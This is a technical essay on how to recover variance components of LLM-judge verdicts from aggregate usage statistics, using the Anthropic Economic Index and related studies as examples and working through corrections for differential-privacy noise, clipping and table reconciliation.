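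Rewording the question is an easy way to add observers, since an observer is a model together with its question. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a design in which a judge scored 210 responses under each of three phrasings of the scoring instruction. In simulations, the design recovered the variance components on average, including for a judge that always gives the same score when the wording stays the same. Running that judge twice on one wording would make it look perfectly reliable, but comparing its scores across the three phrasings shows how much they depend on the wording. Using three phrasings with only one model still doesn't show how much models differ from each other.

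### Adding counts and standard deviations

For yes-or-no verdicts, a rate p based on n conversations has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the number of conversations in each cell is enough to calculate the sampling error. With 1,000 conversations per cell, this variance averages 0.7 squared points over the six cells, which lowers the interaction estimate from 6 to 5.3. With 100 per cell, it averages 7.1, which is more than the estimate itself, so the same six rates would be no evidence of an interaction.

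For ratings on a scale, the table also needs to include the standard deviation, because an average of 3 out of 5 could come from a context where every conversation scores 3 or from one split evenly between 1 and 5. The standard deviation within a cell reflects both the conversation effect and the error, but doesn't show how much each contributes.

Subtracting 0.7 or 7.1 is correct if A and B read separate samples. If they read the same conversations, they share some of the sampling error, which cancels when the analyst compares their rates. The amount that cancels depends on how often A and B disagree about the same conversation, which cannot be determined from rates and counts.

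### Two verdicts on the same conversation

Rates do set limits on disagreement. Let x be the share of emotional-support conversations that both observers flag. Since A flags 17% and B flags 9%, the four possible outcomes have these shares:

| | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | x | 0.17 − x |
| A does not flag | 0.09 − x | 0.74 + x |

No share can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 0.09. The observers disagree in the two cells where only one of them flags, which add up to 0.26 − 2x. Setting x to 0.09 and then to 0 gives the limits of 8% and 26% mentioned earlier. In general, for rates p and q,

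max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(p, q)

These limits are named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and *Generalized Fréchet Bounds for Cell Entries in Multidimensional Contingency Tables* (2017) extends them to tables with more than two dimensions. Privacy researchers study them to prevent people from inferring cell values. According to *Fibers of multi-way contingency tables given conditionals* (2014), tight bounds on a cell mean a higher risk of disclosure. If B flagged only 0.1% of emotional-support conversations, the analyst could place disagreement between 16.9% and 17.1%, and an intruder would know nearly as much about the cell as if the company had published it.

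In the example, the bounds are too wide to settle whether there is an interaction. Suppose A and B read the same 100 conversations in each context. The sampling error in the interaction estimate is then 1.9 squared points if they disagree as little as possible in every context, and 7.9 if they disagree as much as possible. The estimate is 6, so the interaction would be mostly real at the lower bound but could be entirely chance at the upper bound. The analyst could use a table of joint verdicts to find out which is the case.

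Joint verdicts also reveal the conversation variance. Suppose the company reports that both observers flagged 6% of emotional-support conversations. If the verdicts were independent, the share would be 0.17 × 0.09, or about 1.5%. The difference, 0.0447, is the covariance of the two verdicts. In the model, the conversation effect is the only thing A's and B's verdicts on a conversation share within a context, so its variance equals this covariance. This is about a third of the variance in A's verdicts, which is 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141.

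A's remaining variance still combines its lasting disagreements with B about particular conversations and changes in its answers between runs. Publishing A's verdicts from two runs on the same conversations would separate the two. If A and B had never flagged the same conversation, the covariance would be −0.015. A variance can't be negative, so the analyst would conclude that the two observers look for different things and that the model doesn't fit.

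| Release | Context variance | Observer variance | Interaction variance | Conversation effect and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins, same mix for every observer | Upper limit only | Upper limit only | No | No |
| Margins, different mixes | No | No | No | No |
| Rate for each context and observer | Yes | Yes | Mixed with sampling error | No |
| The same with counts and standard deviations, separate samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only their sum |
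| The same with counts and standard deviations, shared conversations | Yes, if cells are large | Yes | Within limits | Only their sum |
| Joint verdicts with counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conversation variance, but error remains mixed |
| Joint verdicts with repeated runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | All separate |
| One observer, with means, counts and standard deviations | Only together with interaction | No | No | Only their sum |

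### Fitting a mixed model without the conversations

Analysts usually estimate variance components with a linear mixed model, a regression that treats some effects, such as those of contexts, as random draws from a population. The software is designed for data with one row per conversation, but Limpoco, Faes and Hens (2024), in *Linear mixed modelling of federated data*, showed that it can produce the same estimates from only each group's sample size, means and covariances. They had in mind hospitals that can't share patient records.

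The simplest case has one observer and random contexts. Write τ² for the variance between contexts and σ² for the variance within them. A context with n conversations, mean ȳ and standard deviation s contributes to the log-likelihood minus one half of

(n − 1) ln σ² + ln(σ² + nτ²) + (n − 1)s²/σ² + n(ȳ − μ)²/(σ² + nτ²)

plus a constant. The individual answers have disappeared, because the sum of their squared distances from μ equals (n − 1)s² + n(ȳ − μ)². Two contexts with the same n, ȳ and s therefore lead to the same estimates, whatever their conversations look like.

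When two observers judge the same conversations, the likelihood also depends on the covariance of their verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, the joint table provides this covariance, so a release that omits the covariance doesn't meet the conditions of the result.

Limpoco and colleagues generate artificial data so that ordinary software can fit the model. They draw random numbers for each group, then shift and rescale them to match the published means and covariances exactly. They tested the method on 15,068 coronavirus tests from 70 clinics at a children's hospital in Pennsylvania, for which they also had the real records. The real and artificial data gave the same regression coefficients and the same standard deviations, 0.0216 between clinics and 0.1222 within them.

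The method can't reproduce the residuals, the distances between individual observations and the model's predictions. Scaled residuals ranged from −9.3 to 1.2 in the real data, a very lopsided distribution, but from −4.6 to 3.7 in the invented data, so an analyst with only the summaries would have seen no sign of a problem. This matters more for skewed quantities, such as the time a task takes, than for yes-or-no verdicts, where the rate and the count already determine how many conversations received each verdict.

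### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring report on what people use Claude for, comes close to the format that Limpoco and colleagues require. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled one million Claude.ai conversations from one week in November 2025. It matched them to task descriptions in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and also grouped them into clusters of similar requests. A Claude model answered questions about each conversation, including how long a person would need for the task without AI and whether Claude completed it.

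Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) lists the mean, median, standard deviation, count and confidence intervals for each numeric question, by task and by request cluster. For questions with fixed answers, it gives counts and percentages. An analyst can put these figures into the likelihood above to estimate how much tasks differ. Anthropic (2026) compares two large clusters. The rater judged 61% of software-development requests successful and 78% of requests for help with everyday life. It estimated that the software tasks would take a professional 3.3 hours without AI and the everyday tasks 1.8 hours.

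With one rater, though, the variance between contexts includes the interaction. In the running example, the variance between contexts is 43 squared points for A's rates and 13 for B's. Their average, 28, is the context variance of 22 plus the interaction variance of 6. An analyst who had only A's column would overestimate the context variance by 21, and one who had only B's would underestimate it by 9. The 17-point difference in success rates between software and everyday requests is ambiguous in the same way. Claude may fail more often at programming, or the rater may recognise failure more easily when code produces an error message.

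Observer variance is not identifiable at all. A rater that is generous everywhere raises every mean by the same amount, which looks like a higher overall success rate.

A comparison between editions involves two raters, but each rated a different period. The share of conversations in which users hand over a task with minimal back-and-forth fell from 39% in August 2025 to 32% in November. Between the two reports, Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the rater. Anthropic suggests that new product features may have encouraged more collaboration, and mentions earlier tests in which changing the model had mostly modest effects. A modest effect could still account for a few of the 7 percentage points. Having both models rate the same month would have shown how much of the drop came from changing the rater.

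Comparisons between products can also be affected by how much the rater sees. The rater judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful, but only 49% of the records from the API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. The rater could read the entire conversation on Claude.ai, whereas each API record contains one request and one response, with no link to earlier exchanges. Some of the 18-point gap may therefore come from judging API exchanges without their earlier context.

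Anthropic used a second observer when it developed the questions. A researcher rated a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback and so given permission to read them. Anthropic dropped or revised questions the model performed badly on, and describes the final set as directionally accurate. But people who send feedback are unlikely to be typical, and the published tables don't include the researcher's ratings.

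Adding a second rater to this format would not be enough for the full decomposition. Because the tables combine a task with only one question at a time, they would show the success rate each rater reported for each task, but not how often the raters agreed about the same conversation.

### Three research groups with three sets of questions

Anthropic's 2026 pilot brought in new questions from three outside research groups, which might seem to supply the missing observers. The groups were a team from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, a team from Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

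| Group | Product | Conversations | Subject of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 249,834 | Stakes of the task, user control, learning, friction |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | About 250,000 | Users' feelings and Claude's behaviour |
| METR | Claude Code | About 250,000 | Time the work would have taken without AI |

Anthropic started the partnerships in February 2026. Each group wrote its own facets, with technical help from Anthropic. After tests on public chats from the WildChat collection and a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each set of facets on a separate random sample of personal-account conversations from April and May. Its staff checked the resulting clusters and redacted or removed a few per cent of them. The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the descriptions and tallies. No conversation-level record connected one group's answers with another's.

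Stanford and Oxford drew separate random samples from Claude.ai. If they had asked the same question through two different models, they could have compared overall rates near 10% with a standard error of less than 0.1 points. Rates by topic would also have shown the interaction between model and topic. The separate samples would only have prevented them from measuring how much the two models' verdicts overlapped.

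The main obstacle to comparing the Stanford and Oxford studies is that they measured different things. Stanford found friction, meaning anything that slows users down, in 49.7% of conversations, while Oxford studied states such as frustration. If Oxford found a lower rate of frustration, that could be because many users take obstacles calmly, so the comparison would not show how strictly either study applied its question. METR's study differs from the other two in both question and product, so comparing it with either one cannot separate the effects of those two differences.

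Within one study, the rater stays the same, so its general strictness cancels when researchers compare contexts. The Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), relies on this to compare 19 countries. Where governments scored higher on an outside index of AI readiness, users more often asked Claude to explain things (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used its output directly (−0.46). How often Claude taught was almost unrelated to the index (0.16). Shao and colleagues conclude that countries differ mainly in how users engage, rather than in what the assistant does. This is plausible, but a rater that recognises requests for explanation more easily in some languages than in others could produce the same correlations.

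Their checks couldn't rule this out. For each facet, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand. The model's labels initially matched 56% of theirs, and they reworded the prompts until all of them matched. Because they had used these conversations to improve the prompts, the final match is weaker evidence of accuracy than ten correct answers on new conversations, which would themselves be compatible with a true accuracy of 75%.

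They also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations and used normalized entropy to measure how evenly the labels were spread over the available categories. This measure is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. Four important facets scored between 0.75 and 0.80, so their labels vary, but a rater choosing labels at random would score close to 1.

The Stanford data contain one pair of near-duplicate measures. One facet sorted conversations by the stakes of their task, with "high stakes" as the highest category. A separate yes-or-no question asked whether the conversation involved a high-stakes task, to select conversations for further description. The "high stakes" category held 12% of the 66% of conversations with a task to rate, or about 7.9% of all conversations. The yes-or-no question selected 7.8%.

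These two wordings are almost equally strict, but the rates alone allow disagreement on anywhere from about 0.1% to 15.7% of all conversations. Shao and colleagues don't report the overlap, but an analyst may be able to find it in the release's cross-tabulations between facets. The overlap would measure how wording affects one judgement about users' tasks, but not differences between models.

For part of its work, METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with completion times from an earlier study of developers, which are a better check than a second rater. Anthropic reports that the two were correlated. The correlation supports using the estimates to rank tasks, but it doesn't establish the amount of time saved, because it would be just as high if Claude overestimated every task by a factor of two.

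METR's study also overlaps in subject with Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. But the two studies differ in period, sample and questions, and any of these could explain a difference in their results.

### Linking users' answers to their conversations

Anthropic came closer to joining two observers in a survey it launched in April 2026. For its June Economic Index report, it linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their own use of Claude, sampling up to 20 sessions per person and excluding anyone with fewer than five. A classifier labelled the sessions, and Anthropic calculated the relationships inside its privacy-preserving system before publishing the aggregates.

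One survey question asked people what share of their work tasks AI could already do on its own. Those whose sessions the classifier more often labelled as automated, meaning Claude did the task with little or no input from them, tended to report a higher share. If Anthropic had published only the average survey answer and the average automation rate, the figures would have been compatible with a positive relationship, a negative one or none. Linking the survey answers to the usage data before aggregating preserved the covariance, which the three pilot studies couldn't do across groups.

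The number of sessions per person limits the precision of these relationships. For someone who delegates half the time, an automation share based on 20 sessions has a standard error of 11 points, and one based on five sessions has a standard error of 22. Anthropic reports that women's automation share was 7.3 points, or 0.33 standard deviations, below men's in comparable occupations, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points across respondents. Much of the apparent variation between people may therefore be sampling error. If so, automation share is more strongly related to survey answers than the published results show.

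The survey still doesn't isolate observer variance, because users answered about their whole job, while the classifier was applied to only a handful of sessions. Anthropic also compared users' answers with the share of each occupation's tasks it had already observed people doing with Claude. The two measures rose together across occupations, but users consistently gave higher figures. Anthropic attributes this to few people doing every task in their occupation, and to the survey respondents being mostly people who use AI more. Differences in how the observers view the work are therefore mixed up with differences in the work itself, as they are when parents and teachers describe a child.

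In a more useful design, Anthropic would ask users whether Claude had completed the task in a particular session and pair each answer with the rater's verdict on that session. It could then publish these paired verdicts for each kind of task. Its reported survey results don't include such a question.

### Errors that all observers share

Even joint verdicts from many observers would not distinguish a real context effect from errors that the observers share. Suppose 5% of emotional-support conversations contain sincere condolences that both A and B mistake for flattery. Without these errors, A would flag 12% of the conversations in this context and B would flag 4%, for an average of 8%, the same as for legal advice. The estimated context variance would fall from 22 squared points to about 5, while the observer and interaction variances would stay the same.

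An aggregate table cannot separate an error that observers share in context c from the context effect itself. If α(c) is the context effect and b(c) is the shared error, every report contains the sum α(c) + b(c), and any division of that sum between the two terms fits the data equally well. Joint verdicts can even make the result look more trustworthy, because observers A and B mistakenly flag the same condolences and so agree more often.

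Adding observers helps only if some of them don't make the same error. Models from one developer may well make similar errors, and Anthropic's raters are all versions of Claude. For example, Anthropic has noticed that Claude may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If every rater did this, legal conversations would appear to contain more misconduct than other conversations, and comparing the raters would not reveal the error.

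Detecting such an error takes information from outside the table. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small crossed study using a broad set of models, with the results checked against human labels where these exist. Outsiders can do this on public chats such as WildChat, provided the human labellers don't also mistake condolences for flattery. To apply the result to Claude, they would have to assume that the raters make the same errors on Claude's conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so a test on it might include too few conversations about grief or legal trouble to reveal the error.

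## How privacy noise enters the variance estimates and how to subtract it

Many of these releases contain random noise, which makes contexts look more different than they are and makes observers appear to disagree. An analyst who knows how the company drew the noise can calculate the variance it adds on average and subtract that amount. De Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, treats the noise as one more source of uncertainty, with the advantage that its distribution is known.

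### The noise in a released rate

Suppose observer A flags some of the n conversations in a context. The company adds a Laplace draw of scale b to the count and publishes the result together with the exact n. A Laplace draw has a variance of 2b², and dividing the count by n divides this variance by n². If A's long-run flagging rate in the context is p, the released rate has two errors:

sampling variance = p(1 − p)/n

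noise variance = 2b²/n²

Doubling the number of conversations halves the sampling variance but cuts the noise variance to a quarter. Noise therefore matters most in small contexts. The two variances are equal at

n = 2b²/(p(1 − p))

The scale b is the sensitivity Δ divided by ε, so the break-even size depends on how much the company publishes about each protected unit. The table uses ε = 1 and a flagging rate of 10%. Two observers who each answer five questions, for example, give ten rater-questions.

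| Release | Δ | b | Break-even n |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater-question, protecting each conversation | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| Ten rater-questions, protecting each conversation | 10 | 10 | 2,222 |
| Ten rater-questions, protecting users with up to ten conversations | 100 | 100 | 222,222 |

Asking ten times as many questions requires a context a hundred times as large, because the formula uses the square of b. With Gaussian noise, asking ten questions instead of one multiplies the noise variance by 10 rather than 100. Allowing each user ten conversations instead of one still multiplies it by 100, because all ten may fall in one cell and change the same count.

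Some systems add whole-number noise so that the published counts remain whole numbers. Kuo, Chiu and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Hierarchical Count-of-Counts Histograms*, prefer this noise partly for its lower variance. For b = 1, the variance falls only from 2 to 1.84, and for b = 10 it barely changes.

Extra contexts don't increase b if the guarantee protects single conversations, because each conversation belongs to only one context. Liu and colleagues use this property, called parallel composition, to give every cluster in Urania the whole budget for keyword counts.

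Under a guarantee that protects users, each context can no longer use the full privacy budget, because one user can appear in several contexts. A user with forty conversations may have asked about custody, loneliness and code, and removing this user changes the counts in all three contexts. If the company keeps one conversation per user in each of 50 contexts, ten rater-questions have a sensitivity of 500. Limiting each user to ten conversations across all contexts reduces the sensitivity to 100, however many contexts there are.

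### Subtracting the known variance

A released rate is the true rate for the context plus sampling error plus noise. These parts are independent, so their variances add up, and the analyst can rearrange the sum:

context variance = observed variance − average sampling variance − average noise variance

The observed variance is the ordinary sample variance of the released rates across contexts. The noise variance follows from b and n. To estimate the sampling variance, the analyst has only the noisy rate r, and the noise makes r(1 − r) slightly too small on average. The following estimate corrects for this:

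sampling variance of one context = (r(1 − r) + 2b²/n²)/(n − 1)

The method needs released rates from every context, including the small ones that a minimum cell size would remove. With a single observer, its result still includes the interaction variance.

Suppose the true rates average 10% across contexts, with a variance of 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 5 percentage points). Each context has 200 conversations, and b is 10. The noise variance is then 2 × 100/40,000 = 0.005, twice the context variance. The sampling variance is about 0.0004, so the released rates have an expected variance of 0.0079. On average, an analyst who subtracts only the sampling variance gets 0.0075, three times the true value. Subtracting the noise variance as well gives the true value of 0.0025.

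A single release can be far from this average. With C contexts and a total variance of V, the squared standard error is approximately

2V²/(C − 1) + 12b⁴/(n⁴C)

The first term would be enough if everything followed a normal distribution. The second accounts for Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often than normal noise does. With 50 contexts, the standard error is 0.0020, compared with 0.0016 if the analyst leaves out the second term. At a standard error of 0.0020, an estimate of 0.0025 would be only 1.2 standard errors above zero, and roughly one release in nine would give a negative variance estimate. With 500 contexts, the standard error falls to 0.0006.

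Without noise, 50 contexts would give a standard error of 0.0006. In this example, subtraction removes the bias, but the analyst needs about ten times as many contexts to recover the lost precision. *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (Asiaee and Pal, 2026) proves a lower bound on this kind of loss for a broad family of statistical models, so a better estimator could not avoid it entirely.

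More contexts help only if each one keeps its 200 conversations. If the company has 10,000 conversations in total, spreading them over more contexts soon makes the estimate useless:

| Contexts | Conversations in each | Noise variance | Standard error of context variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.0048 |
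| 500 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.050 |

In the last row, the standard error is 20 times the quantity of interest. Splitting the data into hundreds of narrow clusters uses no extra privacy budget under conversation-level protection, but it can easily make the estimate too noisy to answer the question. The best choice here is about 20 contexts with 500 conversations in each.

### What happens to an analyst who ignores the noise

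The best-known case outside official statistics is a dataset about web links shared on Facebook, with noise added to more than 40 trillion cell values. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) showed that analyses that ignore the noise in such data can understate a relationship, exaggerate it, reverse its sign or misstate its uncertainty. Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* gives the same warning and calls ignoring the noise a mistake in most situations.

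Understatement is the simplest of these errors to reproduce. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether users return more often in contexts where the AI system flatters more, and fits a straight line to predict the return rate from A's flagging rate. The slope is the covariance of the two rates divided by the variance of A's rate. Noise doesn't change the covariance on average, but it increases the variance. In the worked example, noise and sampling error together raise the variance from 0.0025 to 0.0079, so the estimated slope is about 31% of the true one.

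Noise can change the sign of a regression slope when the analyst uses two noisy rates as predictors. For example, suppose that flattery and reassurance, in units that give each a true variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.8 across contexts. The return rate truly rises by 1 for each unit of flattery and falls by 0.5 for each unit of reassurance. If noise doubles the variance of both measures, ordinary regression gives slopes of about +0.29 for flattery and +0.04 for reassurance. Reassurance now appears to raise the return rate because its slope includes part of the effect of flattery that the noisy flattery measure misses.

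Evans and King correct the regression by subtracting the known noise variance before dividing. The results then have the same meaning as results from the confidential data, but with larger standard errors. According to the project page for *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, they released the method as an R package called PrivacyUnbiased, and Facebook made a Python version.

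### The Fay–Herriot model

The simple subtraction weights every context equally, which works badly when the contexts differ in size. With b = 10, the noise variance is 0.0002 in a context of 1,000 conversations and 0.08 in a context of 50, so a few small contexts could determine the result.

Statistical agencies have a standard model for this situation. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot needed estimates of income for small places, where each survey sample was too small to trust alone. They adapted the James–Stein estimator, which improves a set of noisy averages by moving them towards a common value. The model has two levels:

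released rate in context c ~ Normal(true rate in c, v(c))

true rate in context c ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here v(c) is the known error variance of the context and τ² is the context variance. For usage statistics, v(c) is the sampling variance plus 2b²/n². The mean μ can depend on known features of a context, such as its average conversation length. The model assumes normal distributions, but Das and Drechsler cite several successful applications to yes-or-no outcomes.

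An analyst can estimate μ and τ² by maximum likelihood. If τ² is 0.0025, the context with 1,000 conversations has about 30 times as much weight as the one with 50 in the estimate of the mean, and about 900 times as much in the estimate of τ².

In surveys, the assumption that v(c) is known is weak. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) explains that agencies have to estimate these variances, and usually smooth the estimates before using them because they are noisy. A usage release with a published b is easier to handle because the noise part of v(c) is known exactly, and we can estimate the rest from the rate and the count.

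The model also gives a better estimate for each context:

estimated rate = (1 − B) × released rate + B × μ, where B = v/(v + τ²)

In the worked example, B is 0.0054/0.0079, or about 0.69. If the released rate for emotional support is 25% and the overall mean is 10%, the estimate is 14.7%. More than two thirds of the apparent excess over the mean disappears, because most of the variation between contexts in this release is noise.

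These improved rates are useful for judging one context, but the analyst shouldn't calculate the context variance from them. In the example, their variance is 0.0008, about a third of the true value, while the variance of the raw rates is about three times too large. If a company publishes only shrunken rates, contexts will look more alike than they are.

### Comparing two observers when the noise scale is secret

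All of this requires the noise scale b, which some companies don't publish. Google's study of image conversations, for example, gives a total budget but not b. In *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy*, Gong (2022) argues that a company can publish the distribution of the noise without weakening differential privacy, since the protection comes from the random draws. Gong also shows that analysts need the distribution to draw unbiased conclusions on a wide range of questions.

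If b is secret and there is only one observer, an analyst cannot separate context variance from noise variance when all contexts are the same size. The 0.0075 in the worked example could be all context variance or all noise variance. If the contexts differ greatly in size, the analyst can try to estimate b, because the noise variance falls with the square of the context size n. This works only if true rates vary as much among small contexts as among large ones.

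A second observer solves the problem for context variance. Write A's released rate in context c as A's mean plus the context effect, A's interaction, A's sampling error and A's noise, and do the same for B. Only the context effect appears in both rates, so if the other terms are independent,

covariance of A's and B's rates across contexts = context variance

The noise drops out, whatever its scale. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases, II* (Evans and King, 2020) uses the same property in regression. The paper corrects the variances of the noisy variables but not the covariances, because the noise in one variable is independent of the noise in another.

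In the running example, A's rates of 4%, 9% and 17% differ from their mean by −6, −1 and +7 points. B's rates of 2%, 7% and 9% differ from their mean by −4, +1 and +3. Multiplying the two differences for each context gives 24, −1 and 21, which add up to 44. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of contexts, gives 22 squared points. This equals the context variance from the earlier analysis of variance, so that estimate needed no correction for independent noise. The estimate of observer variance needs none either, because it also subtracts the mean square that contains the noise.

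Each noise draw affects one observer in one context, as an interaction does, so all the noise ends up in the interaction estimate, which is 6 squared points in the running example. If the six rates came from a release with 1,000 conversations per cell and b = 10, noise would account for about 2 of those 6 points and sampling error for 0.7. At b = 16, the two together would account for 5.8, nearly all of the estimate. Without knowing b, an analyst can't tell whether the observers disagree about emotional support at all.

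Even with a published b, an interaction is hard to detect. The gap between A and B is 8 points in emotional support and 2 in legal advice, so the interaction is 6 points. With a separate sample of 1,000 conversations for each of the four rates and b = 10, the sampling variances add up to 0.00037 and the noise variances to 0.0008. The standard error is the square root of 0.00117, or 3.4 points, so the interaction is less than two standard errors from zero.

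De Fondeville suggests describing the harm from noise as a loss of statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect. If the true contrast is 6 points, a test at the conventional 5% significance level would detect it in about 88% of exact releases but only 42% of noisy ones. Reaching 80% power with the noise would take about 1,800 conversations per cell.

With 50 contexts of 200 conversations each, b = 10 for both observers and no interaction, the covariance method has a standard error of 0.0012, compared with 0.0020 for one observer. But if both observers have to share the privacy budget that one would have used, b doubles to 20 and the standard error rises to 0.0033. Adding the second observer therefore clearly helps only if the company was going to publish that observer's verdicts anyway, or if the noise scale is secret.

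The two observers' errors also have to be independent. If A and B read the same conversations, they share some sampling error, which adds to the covariance. With 6% of emotional-support conversations flagged by both, as in the earlier example, it adds about 0.4 squared points at n = 1,000 and 2.2 at n = 200. The company can avoid this by using separate samples, but the analyst then no longer has both observers' verdicts on each conversation.

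### Negative counts and clipping

A cell with few flags will often have a negative count after noise is added. If the company publishes zero instead, the noise no longer averages out, because this clipping removes some of the downward errors and none of the upward ones.

Ko, Ziani and Fioretto (2025), in *Optimal Allocation of Privacy Budget on Hierarchical Data Release*, give the exact size of the bias for a true count N:

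bias = (b/2) × e^(−N/b)

If nobody in a context receives flattery, the published count still averages b/2, or 5 conversations at b = 10. The bias shrinks as counts grow and almost disappears once N is several times b. It therefore raises low rates but barely changes high ones, which makes contexts look more alike.

| Cell, with 200 conversations and b = 10 | True rate | Average rate after clipping |
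|---|---|---|
| A, coding help | 4% | 5.1% |
| A, legal advice | 9% | 9.4% |
| A, emotional support | 17% | 17.1% |
| B, coding help | 2% | 3.7% |
| B, legal advice | 7% | 7.6% |
| B, emotional support | 9% | 9.4% |

The covariance between the observers falls from 22 squared points to about 16.6. The covariance method can't correct this, because clipping raises both observers' rates in the same contexts. The average gap between A and B also shrinks, from 4 points to 3.6, because B flags less often, so its counts are nearer zero and clipping raises its rates more.

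Subtracting 2b² adds to the error because clipping reduces the variance of small counts. At b = 10, 2b² is 200, but the formula from Ko and colleagues gives a variance of 75 for a true count of zero. For B's 4 flags in coding help, the variance is about 95, so subtracting 200 removes 0.0026 too much from the variance of the rate. This excess is larger than the entire context variance in the worked example.

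The simplest remedy is for the company to publish the negative counts. The estimator requires them, even though a rate of −2% looks absurd in a table. If only clipped counts are available, an analyst who knows b can treat each zero as "zero or less" in the likelihood.

A model can also keep its estimates within sensible limits without altering the data first. *Bayesian Methods to Improve The Accuracy of Differentially Private Measurements* (2024) applies this idea to census tables about people and households in US states. The model combined the noisy figures with the known limits on the true ones, and its estimates were more precise than the noisy figures. The study leaves open whether the method would work for counties and smaller areas, where the noise is larger.

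### Forcing the figures to add up

Independent noise also makes tables inconsistent. If a company adds noise to three context counts and separately to their total, the counts won't sum to the total. *Best Linear Unbiased Estimate from Privatized Contingency Tables* (2024) describes this problem in the 2020 US census, where the Census Bureau produced millions of noisy counts of overlapping groups, and different combinations of those counts give different estimates of the same quantity.

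An analyst can use this redundancy to estimate the total with less noise. Suppose each of the four counts has a noise variance of 2b². The published total then estimates the true total with variance 2b², and the sum of the three context counts estimates it with variance 6b². Averaging the two estimates with weights of three quarters and one quarter, respectively, reduces the variance to 1.5b².

Problems arise when the company reconciles the noisy counts itself and publishes only the result. Kazan and Reiter (2022), in *Assessing Statistical Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private, Hierarchical Count Data*, describe how the Census Bureau works down from the nation to the smallest areas, forcing each level to sum to the one above and allowing no negative counts. *Least Squares Estimation For Hierarchical Data* (2024) points out that, as a result, the published counts can be biased and generally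 depend on one another, even though the original noise draws are independent and average zero.

The same step can undermine the comparison of two observers. Suppose A and B read the same 200 conversations in each context. The company adds noise to the total and to each observer's flagged and unflagged counts. It then adjusts each observer's two counts so that they sum to the noisy total, splitting any mismatch evenly between them.

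If the noisy total is 10 too high, each observer's flag count rises by 5. At a rate near 10%, dividing by the inflated total cancels only about 1 of those 5 extra flags, so both observers' rates end up about 2 points too high. At b = 10, this shared error adds 0.0008 to the covariance on average, about a third of the true context variance. The adjustment therefore makes the variance decomposition less accurate, even though it lowers the noise variance of each flag count by a quarter.

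Several privacy experts asked the Census Bureau to publish the unadjusted counts. JASON, a group that advises the US government on science, recommended doing so where it would not create undue disclosure risk. Differential privacy already covers those counts, but Kazan and Reiter note that the Bureau's ε of 17.91 is far above common recommendations, so the guarantee alone offers limited reassurance. *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (2023) says that most analysts would lack the training or computing tools to use the unadjusted counts properly. For the six-cell table, though, a spreadsheet would be enough.

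### Noisy denominators

The calculations above used the exact number of conversations, but a company may add noise to this too. Evans and King (2020) work out what happens when an analyst divides one noisy count by the sum of several. Applied to flagged and unflagged conversations with equal noise, their formulas give

bias ≈ −(1 − 2p) × 2b²/n²

variance ≈ (1 − 2p + 2p²) × 2b²/n²

At p = 0.1, n = 200 and b = 10, the variance is 18% lower than with an exact n, because the noise in the flag count appears in both the numerator and the denominator and partly cancels. The estimated rate is also too low on average, by 0.4 points here and by 1.6 points with 100 conversations. Small contexts would therefore seem to contain less flattery than large ones, even if their true rates were the same.

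Evans and King consider the bias negligible when the noise is moderate compared with the counts. In their simulations, ordinary regression on noisy proportions became more biased as the noise grew, while the corrected version stayed approximately unbiased.

A's and B's rates also share an error if they have the same noisy denominator. When the company adds noise to the total separately, this shared error adds roughly p(A) × p(B) × 2b²/n² to the covariance, where p(A) and p(B) are the two observers' rates. In the worked example, that is 0.00005 when both rates are near 10%, which is too little to matter. It would be 0.0018 if both were near 60%, as they might be for a question about whether the AI system completed the task.

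### Dividing the budget between levels

Usage statistics often have several levels, such as an overall rate, rates for broad categories and rates for clusters within them. A conversation belongs to only one cluster but also counts towards its category and the overall total. The privacy budget therefore has to be divided among the levels, but not among the contexts within a level.

Ko and colleagues prove that, to minimise the total squared error over all cells, each level should get at least as much budget as the level above. Lower levels have more cells, so noise there adds more to the total error. Ignoring clipping, the best share for a level is proportional to the cube root of its number of cells. For a release like Google's image study, with 831 clusters in five categories, this would give 78% of the budget to clusters, 14% to categories and 8% to the overall figure.

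Ko and colleagues tested their method on Wyoming census data, with one state, 128 tracts and 20,975 blocks. Dividing the privacy budget equally produced about ten times the squared bias and about four times the variance of the optimised division. They used older census data to choose the division, because choosing it from the confidential data would itself reveal something about that data.

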